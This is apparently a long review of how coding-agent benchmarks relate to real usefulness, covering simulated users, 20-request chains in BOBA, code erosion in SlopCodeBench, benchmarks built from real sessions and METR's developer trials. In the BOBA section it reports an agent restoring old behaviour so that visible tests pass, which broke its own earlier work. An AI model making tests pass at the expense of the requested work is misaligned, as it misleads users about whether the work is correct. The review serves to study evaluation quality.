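All three groups checked their simulated users, but most of the checks didn't measure realism. King and Flanigan had people read 120 dialogues. In 97.5% of them, the simulated user stuck to the issue, pursued its goal and never claimed to have run any code, which shows that it followed instructions. Raghavendra and colleagues showed that their nitpicker nearly doubled the number of exchanges for most models, but a longer conversation isn't necessarily more realistic. Wu and colleagues came closest to testing realism directly. They showed four people pairs of conversations, one with the real user and one with the simulated user, and asked them to pick the real one. They picked the simulated user 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

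A simulated user's reply can sound human without being what the real user would have said. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) took 89 recorded sessions and gave several user simulators the real conversation up to each of the user's replies. A language model then rated how closely each generated reply matched the real one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The method from SWE-Together scored 51 and the one from SWE-Interact scored 35. When the simulators had to write three replies in a row, the scores fell to 40 and 31.

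The two methods went wrong in different ways. When a new agent left the recorded path, the SWE-Together simulator often had no prepared message that fitted, so it accepted the work or told the agent to carry on. It did this at least once in 96% of its replays. In 53% of its replays, the SWE-Interact simulator asked for things earlier than the real user had, and in 70% it asked for extra work.

Kim and colleagues also replayed each session with two versions of the same agent, one told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and the other told to avoid them. With a realistic simulated user, the second version should do better, judged on both its success and how many messages the user had to send. It won 51% of the comparisons with SWE-Interact's simulator and 56% with SWE-Together's, and neither result was distinguishable from chance. With Kim and colleagues' own simulator it won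 66%. They were comparing rival simulators with their own, and they adapted SWE-Interact's to sessions it wasn't built for. Even so, real developers push back often, so a simulator that gives similar results whether or not an agent repeats its mistakes misses much of what matters to users.

The usual checks don't catch every fault of this kind. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into a simulator, for example by telling it to approve broken work or change its goal. The measures from SWE-Together detected six. Those measures and three other sets all missed a simulated user that favoured one agent, although the favouritism changed the agents' ranking.

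The model that plays the user can also change how coding agents rank. In SWE-Interact, GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 25.3% to 22.7% when Claude Opus 4.7 played the user. When GPT-5.5 played the user, Opus 4.8 led by 30.7% to 24.0%. Neither model scored higher with a user made by its own company. With 75 tasks, the reversal may be noise, but the order on a leaderboard would still have depended on which model played the user.

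Comparisons of simulated users with real people come mainly from outside programming. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success on retail customer-service tasks varied by up to 9 points depending on which model simulated the user. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulated users were more uniform and more cooperative, giving more information at the start and pushing back less when things went wrong. Excessive cooperation would make scores too high, while simulated users who fail to mention a requirement make them too low, so the 25% in SWE-Interact is a poor estimate of anyone's real success rate. The finding that every model's pass rate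 falls when the requirements arrive gradually is much more reliable.

### Twenty requests in a row

Errors can also build up when every request is complete and clear. Suppose an agent completes each request with a probability of 95%, whatever happened before. The chance that it completes 20 in a row is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

If failures are independent, an agent that succeeds on 95% of single requests would fail at least once in nearly two thirds of its 20-request projects. Small differences in the success rate grow over a project. Raising the rate from 95% to 97% increases the chance of completing all 20 requests from 36% to 54%.

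*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested coding agents on 280 chains of 20 requests, built from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request corresponds to one or more consecutive commits that changed both the program and its tests, and a language model wrote the request from the developers' tests. The agent gets each request in a new conversation, along with the code as it stood after the previous request. It has no memory of earlier requests and is never told whether its work passed. After each submission, the grader runs the hidden tests for all the requests so far.

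The agents completed about 95% of single requests when they started from code in which every earlier request had passed. When the ten models worked through whole chains on their own, they finished 51% of the chains with every test passing, and 39% without any failure along the way. The 95% is a share of requests and the 51% is a share of chains, though Cuadron and Gupta present the fall from one to the other as a large loss. If success on each request were independent of the others, the agents would have completed 36% of chains without a failure, somewhat less than the 39% they achieved.

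They did better even though errors carried forward. In a separate experiment with five models, the next request failed its own tests about 9% of the time after a verified success and about 27% of the time after a failure that nobody had pointed out. This is partly because hard requests tend to follow one another. To account for this, Cuadron and Gupta had three of the models try the same requests starting from the developers' correct code. The models failed 6% to 14% of these requests, compared with 22% to 29% when they started from the broken code. The difference was clear for two of the models but could be chance for Claude Fable 5.

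Dependence between requests can raise the share of perfect chains as well as lower it, because failures bunch together. Across all first attempts, 8.6% of requests either failed their own tests or broke something that had worked. If those failures had been spread at random, fewer than one chain in five would have had none. In fact nearly two in five had none, because about two thirds of the failures came in chains that had already had one. Chains also vary widely in difficulty. All ten models finished the same 46 chains at the first attempt, and no model finished another 44. If the models had failed independently, fewer than one chain would be expected in each group.

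Repairs account for the difference between 39% and 51%. An agent sometimes fixed an earlier mistake while working on something else, usually within two requests. But only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again, depending on the model.

Until the first failure, a chain behaves much like a series of independent draws. The risk of failure stays roughly constant from one request to the next, at between 3% and 6% for most models, and compounding it predicts each model's share of chains with no failures to within three percentage points. This is slightly surprising, because hard chains fail early and drop out of the count, which should lower the risk among those that remain. Presumably later requests offset this because there is more existing behaviour to break.

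Breaking existing behaviour was the most common kind of first failure, at 44%. In a chain made from a project called lkml, Claude Fable 5 wrote output without a colon, as the second request specified. On the fourth request, which was only to add a function for lists, it found two old tests that still expected the colon. It put the colon back so that all the visible tests would pass, which broke its own work on requests 2 and 3. The developers had updated those two tests, but the benchmark kept the updated versions hidden.

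Working from agent-written code did little harm by itself. When every earlier request had passed, models did on average one percentage point worse on their own code than on the developers' code. A benchmark that starts each task from human code is therefore a fair guide to performance on agent-written code, as long as someone has checked that code.

A language model reran the doubtful cases and attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures, or 17%, to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or contradicted it. Three of the Claude models could reproduce 14% to 19% of sampled code changes almost word for word, but they did not do measurably better on the projects whose code they could reproduce.

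Chains are more informative than single requests about how the models rank. Success on single requests from the developers' code ranged only from 93.2% to 96.5%, a spread about as wide as the margins of error. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest score and Kimi K3 one of the highest, yet Astra finished 53% of chains and Kimi K3 44%. A pass rate near the top of its scale can also understate progress as easily as exaggerate it. Between Claude Opus 4.8 in May and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, success on single requests rose only from 94.6% to 96.5%, while the share of chains finished rose from 39% to 67%.

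### What happens to the code

In BOBA the agent inherits a design that people started. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) instead has agents start with an empty folder and keep building on their own code. It has 36 hand-written problems, divided into 196 steps called checkpoints. One problem asks for a program that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then more complicated search patterns, then three more languages. An agent whose first version assumes Python throughout will have to rewrite much of it. The instructions describe what the program should do and leave its organisation to the agent.

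The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test of the new feature at 28.1% of checkpoints. That fell to 14.8% when tests from earlier checkpoints were included, so in nearly half of the cases where its new feature worked, an earlier feature was broken. No model passed every checkpoint of any problem.

The agent was still building on its own code when it scored 28.1%, so even that figure is not a single-request score. Orlanski and colleagues never start a later checkpoint from a clean solution, because that would remove the effects of earlier decisions, which they want to study. As a result, they can't separate the effect of bad early decisions from the difficulty of the later checkpoints. Either could explain why the share of checkpoints that passed the most basic tests fell from 65% at the start of a problem to 36% at the end.

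They also measured the code itself. What they call *erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function gets a weight,

$$\text{weight} = \text{number of independent paths} \times \sqrt{\text{lines of code}}$$

and erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. Take a program with one function of 100 lines and 16 paths, which weighs 160, and four functions of 25 lines and 4 paths, which weigh 20 each. Its erosion is 160 out of 240, or 67%. Agents' programs averaged 68%, and 473 human-run Python projects averaged 34%. Erosion rose over the course of 77% of the agents' attempts and in 53% of the human projects. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 let a program's main function grow from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. Agents' code was also 2.3 times as *verbose*, meaning that more of its lines were duplicates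 or matched a known wasteful pattern.

The human projects are an imperfect comparison. Many are large and mature, whereas the agents wrote small command-line programs, which often put much of their logic in one place. Orlanski and colleagues also based some of their rules for wasteful code on habits they had seen in agents' code, so agents are more likely to break them.

It isn't clear that the untidiness hurt the agents. Instructions to avoid sloppy code cut GPT-5.5's erosion from 49% to 21%, but its strict pass rate fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the three models tested this way, tidier code came with slightly lower scores. Problems of three to eight checkpoints may be too short for bad design to cause failures. The maintainers in METR's study, who rejected working code for its quality, would have objected to the design long before it caused any.

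### With somebody checking

Cuadron and Gupta deliberately ran their agents unsupervised, but most developers check their agents' work. A user who tries the feature, or a test suite that runs after every change, will catch some errors before the next request builds on them. If an agent fails 5% of requests and somebody catches and fixes half of those failures in time, the chance of 20 clean requests rises from 36% to 60%. If somebody fixes nine out of ten, it rises to 90%. Results from an unsupervised chain can therefore greatly understate how well supervised work turns out, though this comparison doesn't count the time supervision takes.

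Real agents gained less than this from a minimal check. After each failed request except the last, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the work. The share of chains finished rose from 51% to 59% on average, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. The repairs sometimes broke other things, but when a repair worked, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the mistake had never happened. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 47% of their mistakes in one round when told which tests had failed, compared with 30% when told only that something was wrong. An explanation from a user of what she saw may help even more.

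The agents could not do this check reliably themselves. They ran tests before 97% of submissions, but work that had passed the agent's own tests failed the hidden tests almost as often as work overall (8.3% against 8.6%). When models reviewed finished code, they judged it correctly only 53% of the time. Some accepted nearly everything, and others rejected about half of the correct work.

Developers also normally leave a finished change's tests in the project, a safeguard that the benchmark removes. Most of the existing behaviour that agents broke in BOBA was covered only by hidden tests from earlier requests. An agent that could run those tests would probably have noticed many of its mistakes, including the colon in lkml. Seeing earlier tests may not help every model, since GLM-5.2 did four to five points worse on the next request when it could see them.

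Other features of BOBA make it easier than real use. Its checker catches every fault that the hidden tests cover, while a busy developer misses many. The requests are also unusually thorough. Half are longer than 490 words, and none has requirements that change partway through.

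## Case 7: benchmarks made from real sessions

A benchmark builder can collect requests that developers typed to an agent at work, along with the code they committed afterwards, instead of having a language model play the developer. The tasks still come from finished work, but the developers wrote the requests for an agent rather than for other programmers. Cursor, which builds a benchmark this way, also says it has compared the scores with measurements from live use of its product. Testing predictive validity requires that comparison, and few organisations have both a benchmark and enough users to make it.

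### CursorBench

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in coding agent, which its own engineers use. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) explains how Cursor turns their work into a benchmark. A tool called Cursor Blame traces committed code back to the request that led an agent to write it. In the temperature project, it might link the line `return None` to the message "average is crashing again". After some cleaning, the message becomes the task and the committed code becomes the reference solution. Cursor takes the tasks from internal code and refreshes them every two or three months, so a model is less likely to have seen the solutions.

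Cursor deliberately keeps the requests short and vague. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional interview with the engineer who runs Cursor's evaluations, describes a task that is just an error trace and the word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong module, and the model will reach a dead end unless it challenges this. Such requests may have several reasonable answers, so an AI agent grades the responses and can accept more than one. The agent assesses code quality, efficiency and behaviour as well as correctness, according to TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents*.

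The size of a typical task roughly doubled between the first and third versions. Heloir Yan (2026), in *Five Charts Cursor Didn't Explain*, attributes this to developers giving agents bigger jobs, not to Cursor deliberately making the test harder. In later versions, the mix of tasks reflects Cursor's choices as well as its engineers' habits. The company lists the categories of task it added to each version, including planning and code review in 3.1 and long tasks in 4.0.

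The current version is 4.1. The table shows nine models from its leaderboard, each at its best-scoring reasoning effort and at low effort.

| Model | Best score | Cost per task at best score | Score at low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 65.4% | $10.67 | 45.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.5% | $8.52 | 55.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 61.4% | $8.09 | 23.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.3% | $48.11 | 53.4% |
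| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.1% | $11.88 | 42.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.5% | $9.14 | 47.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54.4% | $8.63 | 31.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 48.6% | $10.19 | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.9% | $7.60 | 23.0% |

Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Claude Fable 5.2 tie at their best settings but are almost 30 points apart at low effort, so the better choice depends on the setting a developer uses.

The ranking also differs from the one on FrontierCode 2.0, where Claude Opus 5.5 led Gemini 4 Argon by 19 points and Grok 4.7 was slightly ahead of Argon. On CursorBench, Opus 5.5 leads Argon by less than two points, and Grok 4.7 trails Argon by eight. Each benchmark could be accurate for a different kind of work, but at least one must be a poor guide for some developers.

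Small revisions can also change how models rank. For version 4.1, Cursor modified the instruction-following tasks and gave agents more time. In Cursor's 4.0 results, Sonnet 5.5 at maximum effort led Argon at high effort by 55.5% to 52.9%. On 4.1, Argon leads by 56.5% to 54.4%. Cursor warns that small differences may not be meaningful. As with FrontierCode, version changes also make progress hard to track. Anthropic reported 72.9% for Claude Fable 5, evidently on an easier version, while the newer Fable 5.2 scores 61.3% on 4.1.

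### The comparison with live use

In March 2026 Cursor published a post called "How we compare model quality in Cursor", which describes a hybrid of offline and online evaluation. Offline evaluation means running models on fixed tasks, and online evaluation means measuring how they do with developers using the product. Cursor had reason to do both, because its engineers had noticed that public benchmark scores no longer matched developers' reactions to new models.

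Heloir Yan describes a chart in the post in which CursorBench's ranking of models is closer to that of the online measures than public benchmarks' rankings are. If that is right, it is the most direct evidence so far that a benchmark made from finished work can predict how models rank in deployment, and that the choice of benchmark matters. But Heloir Yan gives no correlation for CursorBench or the public benchmarks, and doesn't define the online measures.

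*When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability* tries to read the values off the chart. It lists CursorBench scores for nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and online values for four of them. Its readings can't be right as labelled. It treats lower online values as better, so the two models with the highest CursorBench scores would have the worst online results of the four, yet it presents the chart as evidence that the two measures agree. Neither account establishes how closely CursorBench scores match online results.

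The closeness matters because there are so few models. With nine models, even a strong correlation of 0.80 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.29 to 0.96. Showing that CursorBench fits better than a public benchmark is harder still, because both correlations are this uncertain and the claim depends on the difference between them.

The value of the comparison also depends on whether Cursor assigned models to developers at random and hid the models' names. If it didn't, some of the fit between benchmark and deployment results could come from criterion contamination, meaning that the deployment results were affected by who used each model or what they expected of it.

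Another risk is circularity. Cursor built the benchmark because public scores had stopped matching developers' reactions, so its engineers presumably had those reactions in mind when they chose the tasks. A benchmark adjusted until it ranks ten models correctly will rank those ten more accurately than later models. The remedy is to freeze a version, score new models before their release, and check whether the scores predict developers' reactions.

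Cursor also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells its own Composer models alongside those of the companies it ranks. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on several independent coding benchmarks, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but beat both on CursorBench when every model ran at its default setting. Cognition's SWE-2 had no such clear advantage on Cognition's own benchmark.

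CursorBench may still be fair to Cursor customers, because a model trained to work in Cursor's harness may really be better there, and that is where they will use it. The score is a weaker guide for anyone else. Outsiders can't determine whether the benchmark is fair, because the tasks are private and Epoch AI takes its published CursorBench scores from Cursor's leaderboard. The table for version 4.1 includes no Composer model.

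### From session logs to a CropChat task

*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes SessionFarmer, a system that anyone with session logs could use to build benchmarks. The team is from ShanghaiTech University, ByteDance and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Their public benchmark, CropChat, has 242 tasks from 61 projects, drawn from an early copy of SWE-chat with 5,851 sessions and 13,406 code snapshots.

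SessionFarmer first has to work out which conversation produced which code. The logging tool records every session that was open when a developer made a commit, including sessions that had nothing to do with it. SessionFarmer groups neighbouring commits that share an open session and are no more than 24 hours apart. A language model then reads each conversation alongside the code changes and judges three times whether it contributed. SessionFarmer keeps a session only if all three judgments are positive, and this step removes every session from just over half of the 2,708 groups.

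Next, the model divides each remaining group into *work episodes*. An episode is all the conversation and code that belongs to one goal, even if the developer planned the work in one session and finished it in another. An episode is kept only if two independent runs of the model choose the same first and last commit. Further rules exclude documentation, work that needs private credentials, and changes with fewer than 100 or more than 5,000 lines of program code. After these steps, 338 episodes remain.

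An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol rebuilds the software environment for each episode and then writes the task statement. It reads the whole conversation and lists every requirement that was still in force at the end, citing the user's messages that support each one. In the temperature project, the statement would omit the zero and the error message, which the user withdrew, and say that `average()` must return `None` for an empty list. Across CropChat and a smaller private benchmark, 87.6% of the tasks have requirements based on something the user said after the opening message.

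The same agent writes a rubric for clarity, design and fit with the rest of the project. A language model scores a change on each from 0 to 2, where 0 means a fault serious enough to block a merge, and repeats the scoring three times. The change passes if its median total is at least 3 out of 6 and no category gets a 0 more than once.

Most of the original changes came without usable tests, so SessionFarmer has another agent write them. To check that the tests are strict enough, it creates broken copies of the accepted code, each violating one requirement. One project had a list of permitted internet addresses that could contain single addresses, ranges or both. The broken copy let everybody in when the list contained only ranges. The first tests covered only mixed lists and missed this, so the agent added a case.

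A model that has seen neither the accepted code nor the tests attempts the task, as a check that the tests are not too strict. If its solution looks correct but fails, or looks wrong but passes, the test writer has to revise the tests. This is meant to prevent unfair failures like those in the pylint task.

Revising the tests helps, but many errors remain. Lu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra judge 87 solutions by GPT-5.6 Terra on 30 CropChat tasks whose tests had needed revision. The first drafts of the tests rejected 68% of the solutions that Astra considered correct, and the final versions rejected 34%. But the final versions also passed 24% of the solutions Astra considered incorrect, up from 8%. In total, the final tests passed 42 solutions, while Astra would have passed 50. These were the troublesome tasks, so the tests for the rest of CropChat are probably more accurate, but the benchmark's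 pass rates could still be somewhat too low.

### What happens to the mess

CropChat starts with the kind of conversation that benchmarks usually leave out, but removes most of what made the conversation difficult. In one source session, a developer told the agent, "Think harder about the posts page", and asked what could be improved. The agent found a fault in the page numbering and suggested several other changes. The developer replied, "fix them all".

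The CropChat version of this task has six numbered requirements. One specifies which page numbers and gaps the site should show when there are ten pages and the reader is on the fifth. The original agent had to work out what was wrong with the page, whereas an agent taking the test only has to meet the listed requirements.

Lu and colleagues measured how much the merging adds. They had the statement writer work from the opening message alone, and compared the result with a separate list of everything the developer ended up requiring. For tasks that took one session, statements written from the opening message fully covered 49% of the requirements, compared with 78% for statements written from the whole episode. For tasks that took several sessions, the figures were 26% and 75%. An agent in deployment starts with roughly the share of requirements found in the opening message.

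CropChat is made from casual conversations, but its median statement has 348 words, compared with 143 for an issue in SWE-bench Verified, which is made from bug reports. As in SWE-bench Pro, the added details make the grading fairer, but the score then measures how well an agent carries out a request that somebody has already clarified.

The quality check is also selective. SessionFarmer first applies the rubric to the original code and discards the task if that code fails. This removed 34 of the 309 tasks that reached the check. A developer had committed the code in each case, so at least one real user had found it good enough to keep. Dropping these tasks makes sense if the code is to serve as a reference, but it leaves out some of the work done by developers with lower standards or messier projects. SessionFarmer dropped another 18 tasks because the committed code conflicted with the written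 statement.

Four engineers who had written the original code for the private benchmark reviewed 28 of its 56 tasks, with two engineers reviewing each task. They accepted the boundaries of the episodes in 94.6% of reviews, and accepted all the task statements they went on to read. This is good evidence that the statements describe what the developers eventually wanted, but not that developers ask for it that way.

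### Results on CropChat

Lu and colleagues ran four models in three harnesses, with three attempts at every task. The table gives the average share of attempts that passed both the tests and the quality check.

| Model | Codex | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 30.9% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 26.4% | 26.0% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.9% | 24.1% | 25.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.3% | 21.1% | 23.6% |

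Kimi K3 comes first in every harness, so its top rank among these four models is fairly secure. Its lead over Terra is 13 points in Codex but 5 in Pi, partly because Kimi K3 ran out of time twice as often in Pi.

In 22.8% of the combinations of task, model and harness, the agent succeeded on some repeated attempts and failed on others. Kimi K3 in Codex solved 57.3% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 23.8% all three times. Its average of 39.3% is the best estimate of how often it succeeds when a developer asks once. The success rate might be much higher for someone who can recognise a bad result and start again, but would be lower for someone who needs the same job done reliably every week.

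The quality check hardly affected the scores. It rejected 2.1% of the attempts that had passed the tests, whereas METR's maintainers rejected about six in ten of the passing changes they reviewed. The projects in CropChat may have looser standards than scikit-learn or pytest, and the models are newer. The language model that applies the rubric may also be much less strict than a maintainer. On the private benchmark, built from one large company project, the check rejected 12.6% of passing attempts (13 of 103). The engineers Lu and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that the rubrics were sensible, but this does not show that they would have merged the agents' code.

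### Reference code from one company's agent

All the sessions behind CropChat come from Claude Code, because SessionFarmer discarded 919 in other formats. Claude models therefore wrote much of the reference code, and in the posts page example the agent also proposed most of the requirements. This could give other Claude models an advantage. The tests have to accept the reference code, so where the statement leaves a choice open, a model that tends to make the same choices as Claude is less likely to fail. The rubric could also favor those choices, because its author has read the reference code.

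Lu and colleagues did not evaluate any Claude models, so their results can't show whether such an advantage exists. The closest evidence is a breakdown of the results by who wrote the code in the source sessions. Agents succeeded in 36.6% of attempts on tasks where an agent had written practically all the code, 21.3% where a person and an agent had shared the work, and 26.3% where a person had written it. Models from three other companies therefore did best on the tasks with the most Claude-written code. But people probably step in more often when the work is hard, which would produce the same pattern even if who wrote the code made no difference.

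A proper test would use sessions from two companies' agents, say Claude Code and Codex, and run both companies' models on both sets of tasks. If each company's models did relatively better on the tasks from their own agent's sessions, the reference code would be the likely reason. SWE-chat now includes enough sessions with other agents to try this.

OpenAI's models could have a different kind of advantage, since GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the statements and tests and made the trial attempts that the tests had to judge correctly. Kimi K3 beat both OpenAI models in the evaluation, so any such advantage was not large enough to put them first.

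### Keeping the developer's own words

*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes Harvest, a Meta benchmark built from 132 requests, exactly as developers typed them to an AI coding assistant inside the company. One developer wanted a new type added, and told the assistant to "find all the places that anonymizedType is used" and copy an existing example. Other requests use internal names that an outsider wouldn't recognise. Refactoring and new features are more common than bug fixes, and the most common programming language is Hack, which Meta developed.

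Meta can't easily restore its code to an earlier date, because agents need search services and build tools that work only with recent versions. The researchers instead remove the accepted change from the current code and ask the agent to make it again. A change becomes harder to remove cleanly as the surrounding code changes, so they have to keep replacing the tasks. Replacing tasks limits training-data contamination, but a higher score next year could then come from easier tasks or better agents. The researchers can tell which only if enough of the old tasks remain for a direct comparison.

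The requests are realistic but strictly selected. Jha and colleagues used only conversations in which the developer sent a single message and then committed a change that passed review, so each message had already produced acceptable code without further explanation. The temperature project would not qualify, because its developer rejected two versions before she accepted one. Automatic filters then removed requests that tests couldn't check. This process reduced tens of thousands of code changes to 132 tasks, which Jha and colleagues acknowledge are probably cleaner and better specified than most of the company's requests.

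Five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 came first, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within about a point of it, and the researchers advise against choosing among the three based on these scores. They built Harvest partly because live experiments with developers take weeks. Meta is therefore as well placed as Cursor to check a benchmark against such experiments, but the published work on Harvest does not include that comparison.

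### Matching the mix of requests

*RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) focuses on another aspect of realism, how often each kind of work occurs. Its 281 tasks were drawn from 76,155 sessions in which employees of one organisation used OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They include creating files, running commands and looking things up in data as well as fixing code. The mix of tasks is close to that of the original sessions in task type, number of user messages, tools available and number of tool calls. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), none of the four differences exceeds 0.045.

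The requests changed more. Lv and colleagues rewrote each one as a self-contained instruction, filling in whatever the user had left to context. They then counted how many of the rewritten instructions contain certain explicit details, and presented the high counts as a sign of realism. For example, 91.8% state a constraint such as a format or a location, compared with 42.3% in SWE-bench. But in *RealSWE*, 88% of the requests that people had typed to agents stated the problem and little else, so the explicitness in RealClawBench may come more from the rewriting than from the users.

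On RealClawBench, the best of 14 models, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 65.8% of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 solved 65.0%. On CropChat, GPT-5.5 solved about 25%. Both benchmarks come from real sessions and give the agent a complete instruction, yet GPT-5.5's scores differ by about 40 points. CropChat includes only changes of at least 100 lines, while RealClawBench includes many smaller jobs, which probably explains much of the gap. A developer can't use either figure to predict how often GPT-5.5 will succeed without first checking which benchmark's tasks are more like her own work.

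The order of models also changes somewhat between benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 was level with Gemini 3.1 Pro on Harvest, but on RealClawBench it scores 52.1% to Gemini's 57.4% and ranks twelfth of the 14 models.

Lv and colleagues also calculate a score that weights each type of task by its share of real sessions. This is a sensible way to get closer to the success rate in deployment, and other benchmark builders could copy it. But it can only correct for differences between types of task. Of the 40,713 sessions left after removing noise and duplicates, only 5,260 (13%) were both good enough to use and possible to score automatically. If agents do worse on the vague, private or subjective requests among the other 87%, no weighting of the tasks that were kept will show it.

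## Case 8: a developer trial and an evaluator's own work

Benchmarks made from recorded sessions start with real requests, but they still measure whether the work satisfies a grader. METR and Epoch AI have measured something closer to performance in deployment. METR timed developers working on their own projects, with and without AI. Epoch gave AI models tasks that its own staff do, and marked the results by the standard it expects of employees. The models they used also have benchmark scores, so we can compare those scores with the results, although neither organisation set out to validate a coding benchmark.

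### A coin toss for every task

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 bug fixes, features and other tasks that they wanted to do anyway, averaging two hours each. For each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI.

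One bug made a JavaScript function treat the extra exclamation marks in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as separate sentences. The developer assigned to fix it forecast an hour without AI or 45 minutes with it, was randomly assigned to work without AI, and finished in 24 minutes. On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

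Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code, commits or pull requests, and found increases of 14% to 51% with AI. Becker and colleagues point out that AI can raise all of these without raising productivity, for example by writing wordier code or splitting one change into several. They instead measured how long developers took to finish a job they had defined before the coin toss. Finished work went through the project's usual review, and the measured time included work on the reviewers' requests.

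Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics predicted a 39% reduction, and those in machine learning predicted 38%.

Becker and colleagues calculated the slowdown from hours that the developers had also reported. People can evidently log their time on each job and still misjudge the total. Developers' opinions are therefore a risky criterion for any field study, because a model that feels fast might get good reviews without saving time.

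### How a decent pass rate can cost time

The models scored fairly well on SWE-bench Verified. Of the 95 tasks that METR later used in its maintainer review, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 30 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 51. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved between 34% and 63% of the full benchmark, depending on the harness. Since the models could fix a third to a half of such bugs unaided, a developer might reasonably have expected them to save some time.

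Whether it does depends on what the attempts cost. Suppose that a job takes a developer *T* minutes by hand, and that instructing an agent, waiting for it and checking its work takes *c* minutes. The agent succeeds with probability *p*. When it fails, she throws its work away and does the whole job herself. Her expected time is

$$c + (1 - p)\,T$$

which is less than *T* only if *p* is greater than *c*/*T*. If the job takes an hour by hand and the agent costs her 20 minutes of attention, it has to succeed more than a third of the time before she gains anything.

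Suppose the agent passes hidden tests on half of such jobs, but her project would merge only 40% of the changes that pass, about the share that METR's maintainers accepted. If she relies on the pass rate, she expects to spend 50 minutes per job and save ten. But only 20% of the agent's attempts would be merged, so she will spend 68 minutes on average and lose eight.

These numbers are invented, and they make the agent look worse than it is, because a developer can often repair a failed attempt in less time than it takes to start again. But a pass rate still can't be converted into a speed-up without knowing how fast the developer works alone. Someone who has worked on a project for five years does most jobs quickly, so *T* is small and the agent has to succeed more often to be worth using. A newcomer with the same agent and the same pass rate could save hours.

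To find the causes of the slowdown, Becker and colleagues examined 143 hours of labelled screen recordings, along with interviews and project data. They found evidence that five of 21 possible factors contributed and that six did not. The evidence on the other ten was mixed or absent. They note that many of the contributing factors were specific to this setting, and that the result doesn't imply that AI was useless elsewhere. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards.

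AI had the opposite effect on a better-defined task in an earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues, which Becker and colleagues discuss. It gave developers a 56% speed-up in building a basic web server. The developers could see the tests their server had to pass, and AI models had probably trained on a lot of similar code. Both features make the job more like a benchmark task than a day's work on an old project, even though people were doing it.

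The trial is therefore evidence against inferring how useful a model is from its pass rate. It provides no evidence about whether pass rates rank models correctly by usefulness, because developers chose their own tools and METR did not compare one model with another.

### The second trial

The result is now dated, because developers use much stronger models. METR began a new trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. In February, METR (2026) published estimates from more than 800 tasks.

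| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include no effect. The change since the first trial is clearer than the speed-up. If these are 95% intervals from independent samples, the returning developers' result is about 2.3 standard errors from the original one, a difference that chance alone would seldom produce. However, only ten of the original 16 developers came back, and those ten were willing to do half of their work without AI.

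So many developers were now refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI that it spoiled the experiment. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

Among the developers who did join, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. AI saves the most time on such tasks, so leaving them out hides much of the benefit. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on seven out of ten tasks and 50% on the other three, and all ten would take equally long by hand. The true saving is 18.5%, but if developers submit only the first seven, the trial will find 5%.

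METR's trial also had smaller problems. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of these. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and had trouble reporting how long each piece of work took. Some wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the finished work wasn't always equivalent.

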